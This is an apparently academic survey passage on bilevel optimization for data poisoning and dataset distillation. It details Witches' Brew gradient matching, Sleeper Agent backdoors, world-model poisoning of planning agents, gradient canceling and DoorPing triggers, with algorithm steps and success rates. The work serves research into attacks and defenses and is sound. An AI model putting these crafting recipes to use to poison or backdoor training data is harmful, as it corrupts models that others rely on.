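The solver trains two models, one on the weighted data alone and one that is also trained to reduce the validation loss, and compares their losses on each source. If the second model has a lower loss on a source, training on that source probably helps with validation, so the solver raises the source's weight. For the second point in the two-point example, this comparison gives −0.356 with ρ = 10, close to the true value of −0.370.

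ScaleBiO, which learns weights for a language model's data sources, is a penalty method of this kind. It has worked with models of roughly 30 billion parameters, although the fine-tuning datasets in its reweighting experiments were comparatively small. It must hold two models in memory but needs no Hessian or record of training steps. Once it has both models, it can compute the hypergradient for any number of sources using only the two models' losses on each source, which suits a mixture of a few dozen text collections.

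An attacker can use the same shortcut when the inner problem is too complicated to differentiate. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) attacks agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. A robot's developer might periodically fine-tune such a model on the robot's own recordings. The attacker alters a limited share of those recordings so that the robot later plans badly.

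Solving the problem directly would require differentiating through both the fine-tuning and the agent's planning. Hu and colleagues consider this intractable and split the problem into two stages. In the first, they look for a harmful world model that stays close to the real dynamics. The outer variable is the world model, and the inner problem is the agent's search for a good policy under it. Their first-order method, modeled on BOME, penalizes the policy for falling short of the best one available, which avoids differentiating the agent's response.

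Hu and colleagues report large drops in performance on simulated control tasks after poisoning a small fraction of the fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture, pretrained weights and loss function, which is realistic mainly for openly published models. The penalty method produces only the harmful model, so Hu and colleagues use gradient matching to craft the data that would lead a victim's training to that model.

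## Matching gradients, trajectories and kernels

MetaPoison could poison a deep network trained from scratch, but crafting the poisons took far more computation than training the victim. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, several of whom had worked on MetaPoison, put the computation for one attack at 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. The same attack on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, would by their estimate take over 500 days on one graphics processor, while their new method took less than four hours.

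Distillation researchers had a similar problem, since unrolling requires storing or recomputing every training step. Both groups stopped trying to predict how well a model would do after training and instead chose data that reproduce something easier to compute, most often a gradient.

### Dataset condensation

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, simplify the bilevel problem of dataset distillation in stages. They first change the goal so that a network trained on the synthetic images should end up with nearly the same parameters as one trained on the real images. This still requires differentiating through training, and the two sets of parameters may be so far apart that the optimization gets stuck. They therefore require the two networks' parameters to stay close after every training step.

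If two networks have the same parameters and each takes one gradient step at the same learning rate, they remain identical exactly when their gradients are equal. One network can then stand in for both, and the problem becomes

minimize over S: Σₜ D(∇L_S(θₜ), ∇L_T(θₜ)), averaged over random starting networks.

L_S is the loss on the synthetic set S, L_T is the loss on the real training set T, and D measures how much the two gradients differ. The simplification assumes that the two networks do stay close, which Zhao and colleagues observed in preliminary experiments. The algorithm has four steps:

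1. Start a network from random weights.
2. For each class, compute the gradient on a batch of real images and on the synthetic images of that class. Change the synthetic pixels to make the two gradients more alike.
3. Train the network briefly on the updated synthetic images and return to step 2.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, start again from new random weights. Zhao and colleagues do this 1,000 times.

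Each pixel update differentiates through a single gradient computation, so the solver does not store earlier steps. It still needs second derivatives, because the gradient is already a first derivative.

D uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Zhao and colleagues compute one minus the cosine separately for the weights that feed each output unit of each layer, then add the results. In their preliminary experiments, this worked better than joining all the weights into one long vector.

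### Witches' Brew

Geiping and colleagues attack a single target image. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever. Adding that photograph to the training set with the wrong label would be enough, but a person checking the data would notice. The attacker instead makes slight changes to some correctly labeled pictures of Labradors, so that their training gradient imitates the gradient of the mislabeled otter. The attack minimizes

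1 − cos(∇ℓ(otter, "Labrador"), Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, "Labrador")),

where xᵢ is a Labrador picture and Δᵢ is the change to its pixels.

The attacker computes both gradients on one network that has finished training on clean data, and keeps its parameters fixed throughout the attack. The attacker runs 250 optimization steps from each of eight random sets of starting perturbations and keeps the poisons with the best alignment. The calculation uses only the poisons and the target. An attacker who can download a suitable pretrained model doesn't need to train anything or know the rest of the training set.

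The table sets the two methods side by side.

| | Dataset condensation | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Every pixel of a few synthetic images | Small perturbations to about 1% of the training images or fewer |
| Gradient to imitate | That of real images of the same class | That of the target image with the attacker's label |
| Model states | Random starts, and the states reached by training on the synthetic images | One network trained on clean data |
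| Similarity measure | One cosine per output unit, summed | One cosine over all parameters |

Geiping and colleagues match only the direction of the gradient because its size varies greatly during training. For small, thin networks, they found that matching the size as well made the attack stronger.

Gradient matching is closely related to descending the hypergradient. Suppose the attacker maximizes the inner product of the two gradients without normalizing them. The derivative of that product with respect to the poisons is Mᵀ∇F, where F is the attacker's loss and M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives from the implicit formula. Descending the true hypergradient would move the poisons along MᵀH⁻¹∇F. The two directions differ only in the inverse Hessian, so gradient matching makes the same approximation as the methods that replace H with the identity. Using cosine similarity instead stops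 the attacker from improving the score just by making the poisons' gradient longer, but it still ignores curvature.

### A common ancestor in privacy research

The two papers came out in June and September 2020, and both appeared at the same 2021 conference. Neither cites the other, but both cite work on gradient inversion, an attack on privacy in federated learning. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send gradients to a server instead of their data. An eavesdropper can start with a random image and adjust it until its gradient matches the one a device sent. The result often resembles the private image.

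Both groups had published improved versions of this attack. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen wrote one, and Geiping and Moeller, who both worked on Witches' Brew, wrote another with two others. Geiping and colleagues point out that their poisoning loss reduces to gradient inversion if there is one poison and no limit on the perturbation. The best poison is then the target image itself. The citations therefore suggest that distillers and attackers found gradient matching independently, by adapting the same earlier idea.

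In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) cite condensation and Witches' Brew together as examples of gradient alignment. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) starts with a malicious gradient, of the kind a dishonest participant in federated learning could send. It then constructs data with a similar gradient using gradient inversion, which both earlier methods grew out of. The data did less damage than the gradient itself would have, because data cannot produce every possible gradient, but they could still make neural networks fail.

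### What condensation achieved

The next table gives the test accuracy of a small convolutional network trained on randomly chosen real images, on condensed images or on the full dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Images per class | Random real images | Condensed images | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 64.9% | 91.7% | 99.6% |
| MNIST | 10 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
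| SVHN | 1 | 14.6% | 31.2% | 95.4% |
| SVHN | 10 | 35.1% | 76.1% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 14.4% | 28.3% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 26.0% | 44.9% | 84.8% |

Condensation had the largest advantage on SVHN with ten images per class. On MNIST, ten random images per class were nearly as good as condensed ones. Zhao and colleagues also repeated Wang and colleagues' random-start experiments, using the same networks and ten images per class. Condensation raised accuracy from 79.5% to 93.9% on MNIST, but only from 36.8% to 39.1% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST results also varied much less between runs, and the CIFAR-10 runs took half the time and memory.

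Condensed images could generally be used to train networks other than the one used to make them. With one MNIST image per class, images made on a convolutional network trained five convolutional architectures to between 83% and 92% accuracy. Images made on a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutional layers, gave accuracy as low as 53%.

Zhao and colleagues then used the images to choose among 720 network designs, a kind of hyperparameter tuning. Training all 720 on 100 condensed CIFAR-10 images took 19 minutes, plus about 50 minutes to make the images, compared with six days on the full dataset. The design chosen with condensed images reached 84.5% accuracy when trained on all the data, and the one chosen by the full search reached 85.9%. Stopping ordinary training early, with the same amount of computation, also led to a design with 84.5% accuracy but ranked the best designs less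 reliably.

### What Witches' Brew achieved

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poison budget, using ten random targets and eight newly trained victim models for each target. They trained the victims with random crops and flips, unlike MetaPoison's default victims. Bullseye and Poison Frogs are feature-collision attacks.

| Victim | Witches' Brew | MetaPoison | Bullseye | Poison Frogs |
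|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | 86% | 35% | 79% | 53% |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 43% | 4% | 1% |

The perturbation limit was 16 levels out of 255 for ResNet-18 and 32 for the smaller network, except for MetaPoison, which worked better on the smaller network with a limit of 16. Feature collision can evidently work against training from scratch if the network is shallow and the perturbations are large. On ResNet-18, only the attacks that account for training gradients had much success.

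Geiping and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 100% of the time against a victim that trained without random crops and flips, but only 32.5% of the time against one that used them. Success rose to 91% when the attacker also applied random crops and flips to the poisons at every optimization step and differentiated through them.

The attack scaled to ImageNet with a publicly available pretrained model as the surrogate. Altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels caused a newly trained ResNet-18 to misclassify the target 80% of the time. The attack was less successful against Google Cloud AutoML, even with perturbations of up to 32 levels. The attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but was the top answer in only one.

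Filtering for unusual examples gave little protection. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class. A filter that discarded 500 images removed 248 of the altered ones, while discarding 500 at random from that class would have removed about 200. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the effect of any single example, reduced the attack's success to below 15% but lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points.

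### One aligned state is not the final model

The victim's model trains from new random weights and passes through thousands of states that the attacker never sees. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient throughout training, and the learning rate is small enough, the attacker's loss falls until its slope is zero. They acknowledge that continuous alignment is a strong assumption, because the attack optimizes alignment at only one state. A zero slope also doesn't guarantee that the label changes.

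The two-point example from earlier shows that a perfect alignment score doesn't determine the model's output after retraining. The trained model outputs 4/3, and the attacker wants it to output 1. The attacker may add one example with weight 1 and label p. At θ = 4/3, the slope of the attacker's loss is 1/3, and the slope of the new example's loss is 4/3 − p. With a single parameter, cosine similarity compares only the signs of these slopes, so every label below 4/3 gets a perfect score. But retraining gives θ* = (4 + p)/4, which depends on the label chosen.

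| Added label p | Cosine at θ = 4/3 | Retrained model | Attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.333 | 0.056 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.325 | 0.053 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −4 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

The label 1.3 is perfectly aligned but achieves almost nothing. With the label −4, the model moves past the attacker's goal, the two slopes come to oppose each other, and the attacker ends up worse off than without any poison. For an attacker who wants a misclassification, too weak a push is a bigger problem than overshooting, because more confidence in the wrong label doesn't hurt the attack.

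In practice, alignment sometimes lasts throughout training. Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and the gradients of the victim's training batches as a ResNet-18 trained. It stayed positive throughout on poisoned data but turned negative after the first phase on clean data. The alignment may not carry over to other architectures, however. In a standard test with perturbations of at most 8 levels, poisons crafted on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that architecture, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. Crafting the poisons on six networks, two of each type, raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

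### Retraining the surrogate for a backdoor

A backdoor is harder to achieve than the misclassification of a single image, because the trigger has to work on images the attacker has never seen. In Sleeper Agent, the trigger is a small colorful patch. The attacker adds the patch to images of one class, such as dogs, labels them "cat," and computes the average loss on them. The attacker then perturbs cat images from the training set so that their gradient aligns with the gradient of this loss. The training data contains neither the patch nor any wrong labels.

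Souri and colleagues add two techniques to gradient matching. They perturb the images with the largest training gradients, since those images affect the parameters most. They also pause crafting four times to retrain the surrogate on the current poisons, so that the attacker aligns gradients at parameters a victim might reach after training on them. Retraining restores the part of the bilevel problem that captures the model's response to the data, without differentiating through that response.

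The table shows how much each technique contributed on CIFAR-10. The victim was a ResNet-18, the budget was 1% and the perturbation limit was 16 levels.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the same corner | 19% |
| Patch in random positions | 34% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59% |
| Random positions and image selection | 63% |
| All three | 85% |

The poisoned network's accuracy on ordinary images was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% for the clean network, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor. Two earlier attacks that also hid the trigger or kept labels correct succeeded less than 6% of the time under the same conditions. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, retraining the surrogate twice raised the success rate from 22% to 44%.

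The attack weakens when the attacker has fewer resources or less knowledge. Success fell to 25% with 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images instead of 500, and to 37% with a perturbation limit of 8 levels. Poisons crafted on one ResNet-18 worked only about 30% of the time on other architectures. Using four surrogates that were not retrained and did not share the victim's architecture raised the average to 54%. Results also varied widely with the choice of classes.

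### Matching a stretch of training

Dataset distillation researchers dealt with the same weakness by matching more than one step. *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) states the premise of condensation as follows: if the gradients match, the training trajectories will too. But the gradients never match exactly, and small errors can accumulate when a network trains on the distilled images for many steps.

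*CAFE* (2022) identifies another problem. Late in training, most real examples have almost no gradient because the network already classifies them correctly, so a few difficult examples dominate the gradient that the synthetic images are trained to match. Which examples are difficult depends on the architecture, so the images transfer less well to other architectures. Sleeper Agent chooses images with large gradients, and the same effect may contribute to its weaker results on other architectures.

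Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, compare parameters after several steps instead of gradients at one. They first train many networks on the real data and save the parameters after every epoch. Each of these records is an expert trajectory. The distiller then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an expert and one of its saved states, θₜ.
2. Copy that state into a student network and train the student on the synthetic images for N steps.
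3. Compare the result, θ̂, with the expert's parameters after M steps on real data, where M is much larger than N.
4. Differentiate through the N student steps, and update the pixels and the student's learning rate.

The loss is

‖θ̂ − θₜ₊ₘ‖² / ‖θₜ − θₜ₊ₘ‖².

The denominator is the squared distance the expert covered. Without it, the late parts of training, when the parameters barely move, would hardly affect the loss. This method brings back unrolling, but only for the short student run. Because students start from saved states, the distiller can optimize for later stages of training without unrolling the earlier ones.

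In the two-point example without the penalty, two expert steps on the real labels with a learning rate of 0.1 take θ to 0.64θ + 0.72. The student takes one step on a synthetic label s with its own learning rate α, which takes θ to (1 − α)θ + αs. If both start from θ = 0, they match whenever αs = 0.72. A learning rate of 0.1 and a label of 7.2 meet this condition, but longer training on that label would bring θ to 7.2. If the student must also match the expert from θ = 1, the only solution is α = 0.36 and s = 2, which leads to the right model from any starting point. Distillation on real datasets likewise needs many starting states to rule out synthetic data that work from only one.

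With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, trajectory matching reached 65.3% accuracy, compared with 44.9% for the original condensation method and 52.1% for an improved version with random image transformations. With 50 images per class, it reached 71.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.8% for training on the full dataset. On CIFAR-100, it reached 47.7%, compared with 56.2%. Fifty images per class is 1% of CIFAR-10 but 10% of CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 result involves much less compression.

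Zhao and Bilen (2023) argue in *Dataset Condensation With Distribution Matching* that condensation still involves a complex bilevel optimization and second derivatives. To simplify this, they match the features of real and synthetic images without any training. Cazenavette and colleagues report that this method reached 48.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) suggests that gradients may be better to match because, in a convolutional layer, matching them amounts to matching features weighted by their importance to the loss.

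Work on trajectory matching has since focused on which trajectories to use. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) found that the best part of the trajectory to match depends on the size of the synthetic set. As the set grows, matching late training becomes helpful and matching early training tends to do harm. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes several ways to make expert trajectories easier to match. One encourages flat trajectories, another replaces the jagged training path with a straight one, and a third automatically adjusts the length of the matched stretch. *Contrastive Learning-Enhanced Trajectory Matching for Small-Scale Dataset Distillation* (2025) keeps the same loss and tries to improve results for very small synthetic sets.

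*Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) trains the experts on images altered to make them misclassify, which makes them more resistant to such alterations. The aim is for a network trained normally on the distilled images to gain the same resistance. If distilled data can transfer a useful property of the expert, an attacker could in principle use an expert with a harmful one. Poisoning would still be harder than distillation, because the student would also train on the victim's clean data, which would move its parameters away from the expert's trajectory.

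### Canceling the gradient at a chosen model

An attacker can also choose the final parameters without specifying the training trajectory that leads to them. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, pick a bad set of parameters and then look for poisons that would make training stop there. They wanted to explain why availability poisoning did so little damage to neural networks. The next table compares their earlier TGDA attack, at a 3% budget on MNIST, with an attack that overwrites the parameters directly. "Change" is the distance the parameters moved, relative to the size of the original parameters.

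| Victim | TGDA: change | TGDA: accuracy lost | Overwriting, change of 0.5 | Overwriting, change of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.45 | 2.79 points | 22.55 points | 70.87 points |
| Multilayer network | 0.55 | 1.50 points | 20.03 points | 66.90 points |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 | 1.11 points | 24.78 points | 86.15 points |

TGDA moved the parameters far enough to ruin all three models, but in directions that hardly mattered. Overwriting requires access to the model, which a poisoner doesn't have, but it can supply a target. The attacker finds damaging parameters θ_bad by overwriting a surrogate, then solves

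Σ ∇ℓ(clean examples, θ_bad) + Σ ∇ℓ(poisons, θ_bad) = 0.

If the total training gradient is zero at θ_bad, gradient descent stays there once it arrives. Lu and colleagues call the method gradient canceling and say it builds on an earlier attack by Koh and others. Because θ_bad is fixed, the attacker can craft the poisons without retraining anything. The attack on world models by Hu and colleagues also starts with a harmful model and then crafts the data.

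In the two-point example, suppose the chosen model is θ = 1. The clean points and the penalty together have a slope of 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 there, so the poison must contribute +1. Its slope is 1 − p, which gives p = 0, the one label in the earlier table that worked perfectly. The equation fixes both the size and the direction of the poison's gradient, whereas cosine similarity compares only direction. If the poison had a weight of only 0.1, a label of −9 would have the same effect. Lu and colleagues prove that in least-squares regression, with no limits on the poisons, any budget above zero is enough to reach any model.

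In logistic regression, by contrast, gradient steps on the clean data shrink the parameters at a typical bad model, so the poisons must push them outward by the same amount. Lu and colleagues measure each push by the product of the parameters and the example's gradient, and show that no single example, however extreme, can push outward by more than about 0.28. If the clean examples pull inward by 0.14 on average, the attacker needs at least half as many poisons as there are clean examples. If the attacker can add only 3% as many, the attack can succeed only when the average inward pull is at most about 0.008.

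Anyone can compute this threshold without training a model, and no poisoning attack with a budget below it can produce the chosen parameters. This is a much stronger result than showing that one particular attack failed. But it applies only to those exact parameters, and another bad model may have a lower threshold. A budget above the threshold may not be enough if the attacker must also keep the poisons inconspicuous.

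For deep networks, a zero gradient at θ_bad doesn't mean that training will end there, because the loss has many points with zero gradient and a victim who starts from random weights may settle at a different one. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report that gradient canceling damaged a range of models, including residual networks, substantially more than earlier availability attacks did. They also describe gradient canceling as a distillation device, with the bad model as the teacher and the poisons as the data that transfer its behavior.

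### The kernel solution

For some models, a formula gives the result of training directly. As a network's layers become wider, each weight needs to move less during training. In the limit of infinite width, the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel. K(x, x′) is the product of the network's output gradients at the two inputs, so it is large when a training step on one input strongly changes the output on the other. With a squared loss and a regularization strength λ, the trained model's prediction for a new input x is

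f(x) = K(x, X) [K(X, X) + λI]⁻¹ y.

X holds the training inputs, y holds their labels, and K(X, X) holds the similarity between every pair of inputs. The formula contains no training steps or parameters, so ordinary automatic differentiation gives the exact hypergradient with respect to X or y.

In the two-point model, for example, both points have the same input, so every similarity is 1. With labels 1 and 3 and λ = 1, the formula gives 4/3, the same value that training gives.

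Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), introduced in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (2020), applies the formula to distillation. The synthetic images take the place of X, and the distiller adjusts them to reduce the error on real images. Each round can use a randomly chosen kernel so the images don't depend too heavily on one. Because the prediction is linear in y, a variant called Label Solve can keep the images fixed and compute the best labels in a single calculation. For one synthetic point in the two-point example, the prediction is y/2, so the best label is 4, as before.

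Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks (NTGA; Yuan and Wu, 2021) use the same closed-form description of training to poison data. The attacker replaces X with perturbed images and adjusts them to increase the error on clean images. Like unlearnable examples, NTGA is intended to protect data. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) describes NTGA as the first attack of this type to work without knowledge of the victim's model while leaving the labels correct. It also reports experiments in which several newer attacks protected data better than NTGA.

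The formula is more practical for distillation than for poisoning. The linear system has one unknown per training example, so 100 synthetic images need a table of 10,000 pairwise similarities. An attacker who perturbs all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would need 2.5 billion, and would have to solve the system again whenever the images change.

Real networks also have finite width, and their measure of similarity changes as they learn. An ordinary convolutional network trained on the best kernel-based images that Cazenavette and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 reached 36.1% accuracy with one image per class and 46.5% with 50. Images from earlier matching methods gave 28.8% and 63.0%. Solving the problem exactly for an infinitely wide network therefore produced better images than approximate methods that used real networks when there was one image per class, but much worse ones when there were 50.

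## Attacks on tuning, reweighting and distillation

The poisoning attacks covered so far mostly assume that the victim only trains a model on the poisoned data. Many victims also solve an outer problem, such as choosing a regularization strength, weighting their examples or distilling their dataset. Poisons then affect the solution to that problem as well as the model. Tuning and reweighting can undo some of the damage if the victim has data that the attacker cannot alter. Distillation may remove the poison, but it also gives an attacker a new place to hide a backdoor.

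### When the victim also tunes

Biggio and colleagues, and most poisoning researchers after them, treated the victim's hyperparameters as fixed. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, argue that poisoning changes which hyperparameters are best, so a victim who retunes may suffer much less damage.

In the two-point example, the best regularization strength on clean data is λ = 0, at which the model outputs the ideal value of 2. Suppose an attacker raises the label 3 to 4. If the victim leaves λ at 0, the model outputs 2.5 and the outer loss is 1/8. Retuning raises λ to 1/2, which returns the output to 2 and cancels the attack. More generally, if the attacker raises the labels by a total of b, the best λ is b/2, so the learned penalty grows with the attack.

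Lowering a label works better for the attacker. If the label 1 drops to 0, the model outputs 1.5 and the loss is again 1/8, but a penalty would pull the output even lower, so the victim can do no better than λ = 0. An attacker who assumes λ is fixed at 0 has no reason to prefer lowering the label to raising it, but one who expects the victim to retune will lower it.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues put both sides into one outer problem. With P for the poisons, it reads

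Inner problem: θ*(P, λ) minimizes the training loss on the clean examples and P, with strength λ.

Outer problem: choose λ to minimize, and P to maximize, F(θ*(P, λ)).

F is the loss on a small validation set that the victim trusts. In the general version, called a multiobjective bilevel problem, the attacker can have a different objective, such as the loss on a few chosen inputs. The experiments cover the worst case for availability poisoning, in which the attacker also knows the trusted set and tries to raise the loss on it. The attacker cannot alter the trusted set. A victim without a trusted set might tune by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and validation parts, but then both parts would contain poisons.

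Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write the outer problem as a minimum over λ of a maximum over P. Taken literally, this means that the victim chooses the strength λ first and the attacker responds with the poisons P. In practice the attacker usually moves first, and the victim tunes on data that already contain the poisons. Moving second can only help the victim, so an exact solution of the formula would, if anything, overstate the damage.

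### The alternating algorithm

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, solve this problem approximately in these steps:

1. Copy some training examples at random, flip the labels of the copies and put them in the training set in place of clean examples. The flipped labels stay fixed from then on.
2. Reset the model's parameters and train for T steps on the poisoned data with the current λ.
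3. Run the backward recurrence through those steps. It gives the hypergradient of the trusted loss for every pixel of the poisons and for λ.
4. Move the pixels up their hypergradient and λ down its own, and clip both to their permitted ranges.
5. Return to step 2, for 120 to 180 rounds in all.

Both hypergradients use the same vector a from the recurrence, so including λ adds little computation. The 2020 version trained the model twice per round, once to update the poisons and again to update λ in response. Both versions adjust the logarithm of the strength, which keeps the strength positive. For neural networks, each round starts from new random weights so that the poisons do not depend on one starting point.

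The 2023 experiments simulate larger poison budgets by optimizing 350 poisons together, freezing them and then adding another batch. One batch of CIFAR-10 images contains more than a million pixel values, so the attacker cannot use forward-mode differentiation or grid search. The table compares the two sets of experiments, which all use two-class tasks.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0 or 8 | 0 or 8 |
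| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | T-shirt or pullover | Trouser or pullover |
| Photographs | Dog or fish (ImageNet) | Airplane or frog (CIFAR-10) |
| Training examples | 512 | 5,000 |
| Trusted examples | 171 | 500, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10 |
| Largest poison budget | 16.6% | 35% |
| Largest network | 266,433 parameters | 198,785 parameters |

### What a fixed strength gets wrong

In both studies, the researchers crafted a separate attack against each of four victims with different regularization strengths and compared the resulting test errors. The first victim used little or no regularization, the second used a very high constant strength, and the third used the strength that cross-validation had chosen on clean data. The fourth learned its strength on the trusted set while the attacker optimized the poisons.

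For logistic regression, the attack did severe damage when the victim used no penalty or kept the penalty strength chosen on clean data. The very high strength limited the damage, but the model made more mistakes even before the attack. With the learned strength, the error on clean data was about as low as without a penalty, and the model resisted the attack at high poison budgets about as well as it did with the very high strength.

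Neural networks showed the same pattern. In the 2020 experiment on dogs and fish, a poisoning budget of 16.6% raised the error of a weakly regularized network to 12%. When the regularization strengths were learned, the error rose only moderately and leveled off once about 10% of the training data was poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that regularization helped networks more than logistic regression, and suggest that a more flexible model lets the attacker change the boundary between classes more.

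In the 2023 logistic regression experiments, the learned penalty strength rose with the poison budget and then leveled off. As in the two-point example with a raised label, the poisons made the parameters larger and the penalty shrank them again. An L2 penalty, on the squared size of the parameters, and an L1 penalty, on their absolute size, reduced the damage about equally.

These results mainly challenge a 2015 study by Xiao and others, which found regularized linear classifiers highly vulnerable to poisoning. That study kept the regularization strength constant however many poisons the attacker added. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call its conclusion overly pessimistic, and their comparison supports them for a victim who has trusted data and retunes. But the comparison may somewhat understate the vulnerability. Attacking a victim who retunes is a harder optimization problem, and the algorithm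 can stop at a poor solution, so weaker poisons could account for part of the lower error. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the learned strength did slightly worse than the very high constant one at high budgets.

Giving each layer of the network its own regularization strength did not clearly help, since a single strength for the whole network gave very similar test errors. When each layer had its own, the strengths in later layers rose faster as the attack grew. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues read this as a sign that those layers are more vulnerable.

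More trusted data did not always help either, because this attacker also uses the trusted set. Against logistic regression without a penalty, a larger set made the attack stronger on MNIST and CIFAR-10, since poisons crafted on more examples generalized better to the test set. When the penalty strength was learned, a smaller set gave lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but higher error on CIFAR-10. A victim who can keep the trusted examples secret should do better, because the attacker would have to optimize against a substitute set.

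In their 2021 workshop paper, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that organizations that train on untrusted data should retune regularly. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to regression, with an attacker who balances damage against the risk of detection.

### Reweighting as a defense

A penalty restrains everything the model learns, even from clean examples, whereas reweighting can lower the weights of the poisoned examples alone. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention data hypercleaning as a more specialized use of trusted data than their own, and warn that trusted data of limited quality can limit the model.

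Suppose the two-point model has no penalty, and an attacker adds a third point with the label 8. With all weights at 1, the model outputs 4 instead of 2. The hypergradient for each weight is −(θ − yᵢ)∇F/3, where 3 is the second derivative of the training loss and ∇F is the model's output minus the average trusted label. Tuning lowers a weight if its hypergradient is positive. The table gives the hypergradients at the start and the result after tuning, with weights limited to the range from 0 to 1.

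| Trusted set | Average trusted label | First clean point | Second clean point | Poison | Final poison weight | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and representative | 2 | −2.00 | −0.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 2 |
| One label in ten is 8 | 2.6 | −1.40 | −0.47 | 1.87 | 0.22 | 2.6 |
| Only examples like the second point | 3 | −1.00 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Half of the labels are 8 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1 | 5 |

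With a clean trusted set, the poison is the only point whose weight falls, and the model recovers completely. The victim does not need to know how many poisons there are or what they look like.

In the third row, nobody has tampered with the trusted set, but it lacks examples like the first point, so its average is too high. Tuning still leaves the poison with a weight of 0.4, because keeping some of the poison helps the model fit that set. A victim whose trusted examples all come from one hospital, one language or one camera could have the same problem.

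Corrupting the trusted set does more harm. In the last row, every hypergradient has the opposite sign, so the poison keeps its full weight, the clean points lose theirs, and the model ends up further from 2 than it would without any defense. The signs change once the average trusted label exceeds 4, which happens when more than a third of the trusted labels are 8. Ren and colleagues obtained good results with as few as 15 trusted images, and a third of 15 is only five. Such a small set is easy to check by hand, but each mistake in it affects the weights of the entire training set.

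Experiments by Ren and colleagues and by Franceschi and colleagues showed that reweighting can undo much of the damage from wrong labels. But nobody had chosen those labels to defeat reweighting, so the results are better evidence that it works against annotators' mistakes than against deliberate attacks.

An attacker who expects reweighting can craft poisons whose gradients agree with the trusted gradient, so the one-step method would give them weight even if they also push the model toward the attacker's goal. This is difficult in availability poisoning, because the attacker wants to raise the loss that the trusted set measures. It is probably much easier in targeted poisoning. The Sleeper Agent backdoor, for example, barely changed accuracy on ordinary images, so a trusted set of ordinary images would give the victim almost no reason to lower the weights of its poisons. Adding correctly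 labeled images with the trigger to the trusted set would help, but the victim would have to know the trigger.

Reweighting also has many more outer variables than tuning a single strength. A victim with 5,000 training examples and 500 trusted ones would learn ten weights for every trusted example and could overfit the trusted set, as Lorraine and colleagues did in their largest test. An attacker who knew the trusted examples could exploit this overfitting.

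### Backdoors in distilled datasets

Distillation might itself defend against poisoning, because a trigger that appears in only a few hundred of 50,000 real images may not survive when a hundred synthetic images replace them. But distilled images often look strange already, so a person checking them could easily miss a trigger that did survive.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest company that distills datasets for customers or sells distilled ones. The company controls the distillation but not the customer's training. Adding triggers to the finished dataset works poorly because the dataset is so small. When Liu and colleagues poisoned one of 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images, the backdoor succeeded only 15.2% of the time and the model's accuracy was 40.5%.

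Their first attack, NaiveAttack, adds the trigger before distillation. It puts a white square of two by two pixels in the corner of 1% of the real images, changes their labels to the attacker's class and runs an ordinary distiller. The second, DoorPing, changes the trigger throughout distillation:

1. Train a network on the current synthetic images.
2. In the network's second-to-last layer, find the unit with the largest total connection weights. Adjust the trigger's pixels to make that unit respond more strongly.
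3. Put the new trigger on a random 1% of the real images and give them the attacker's label.
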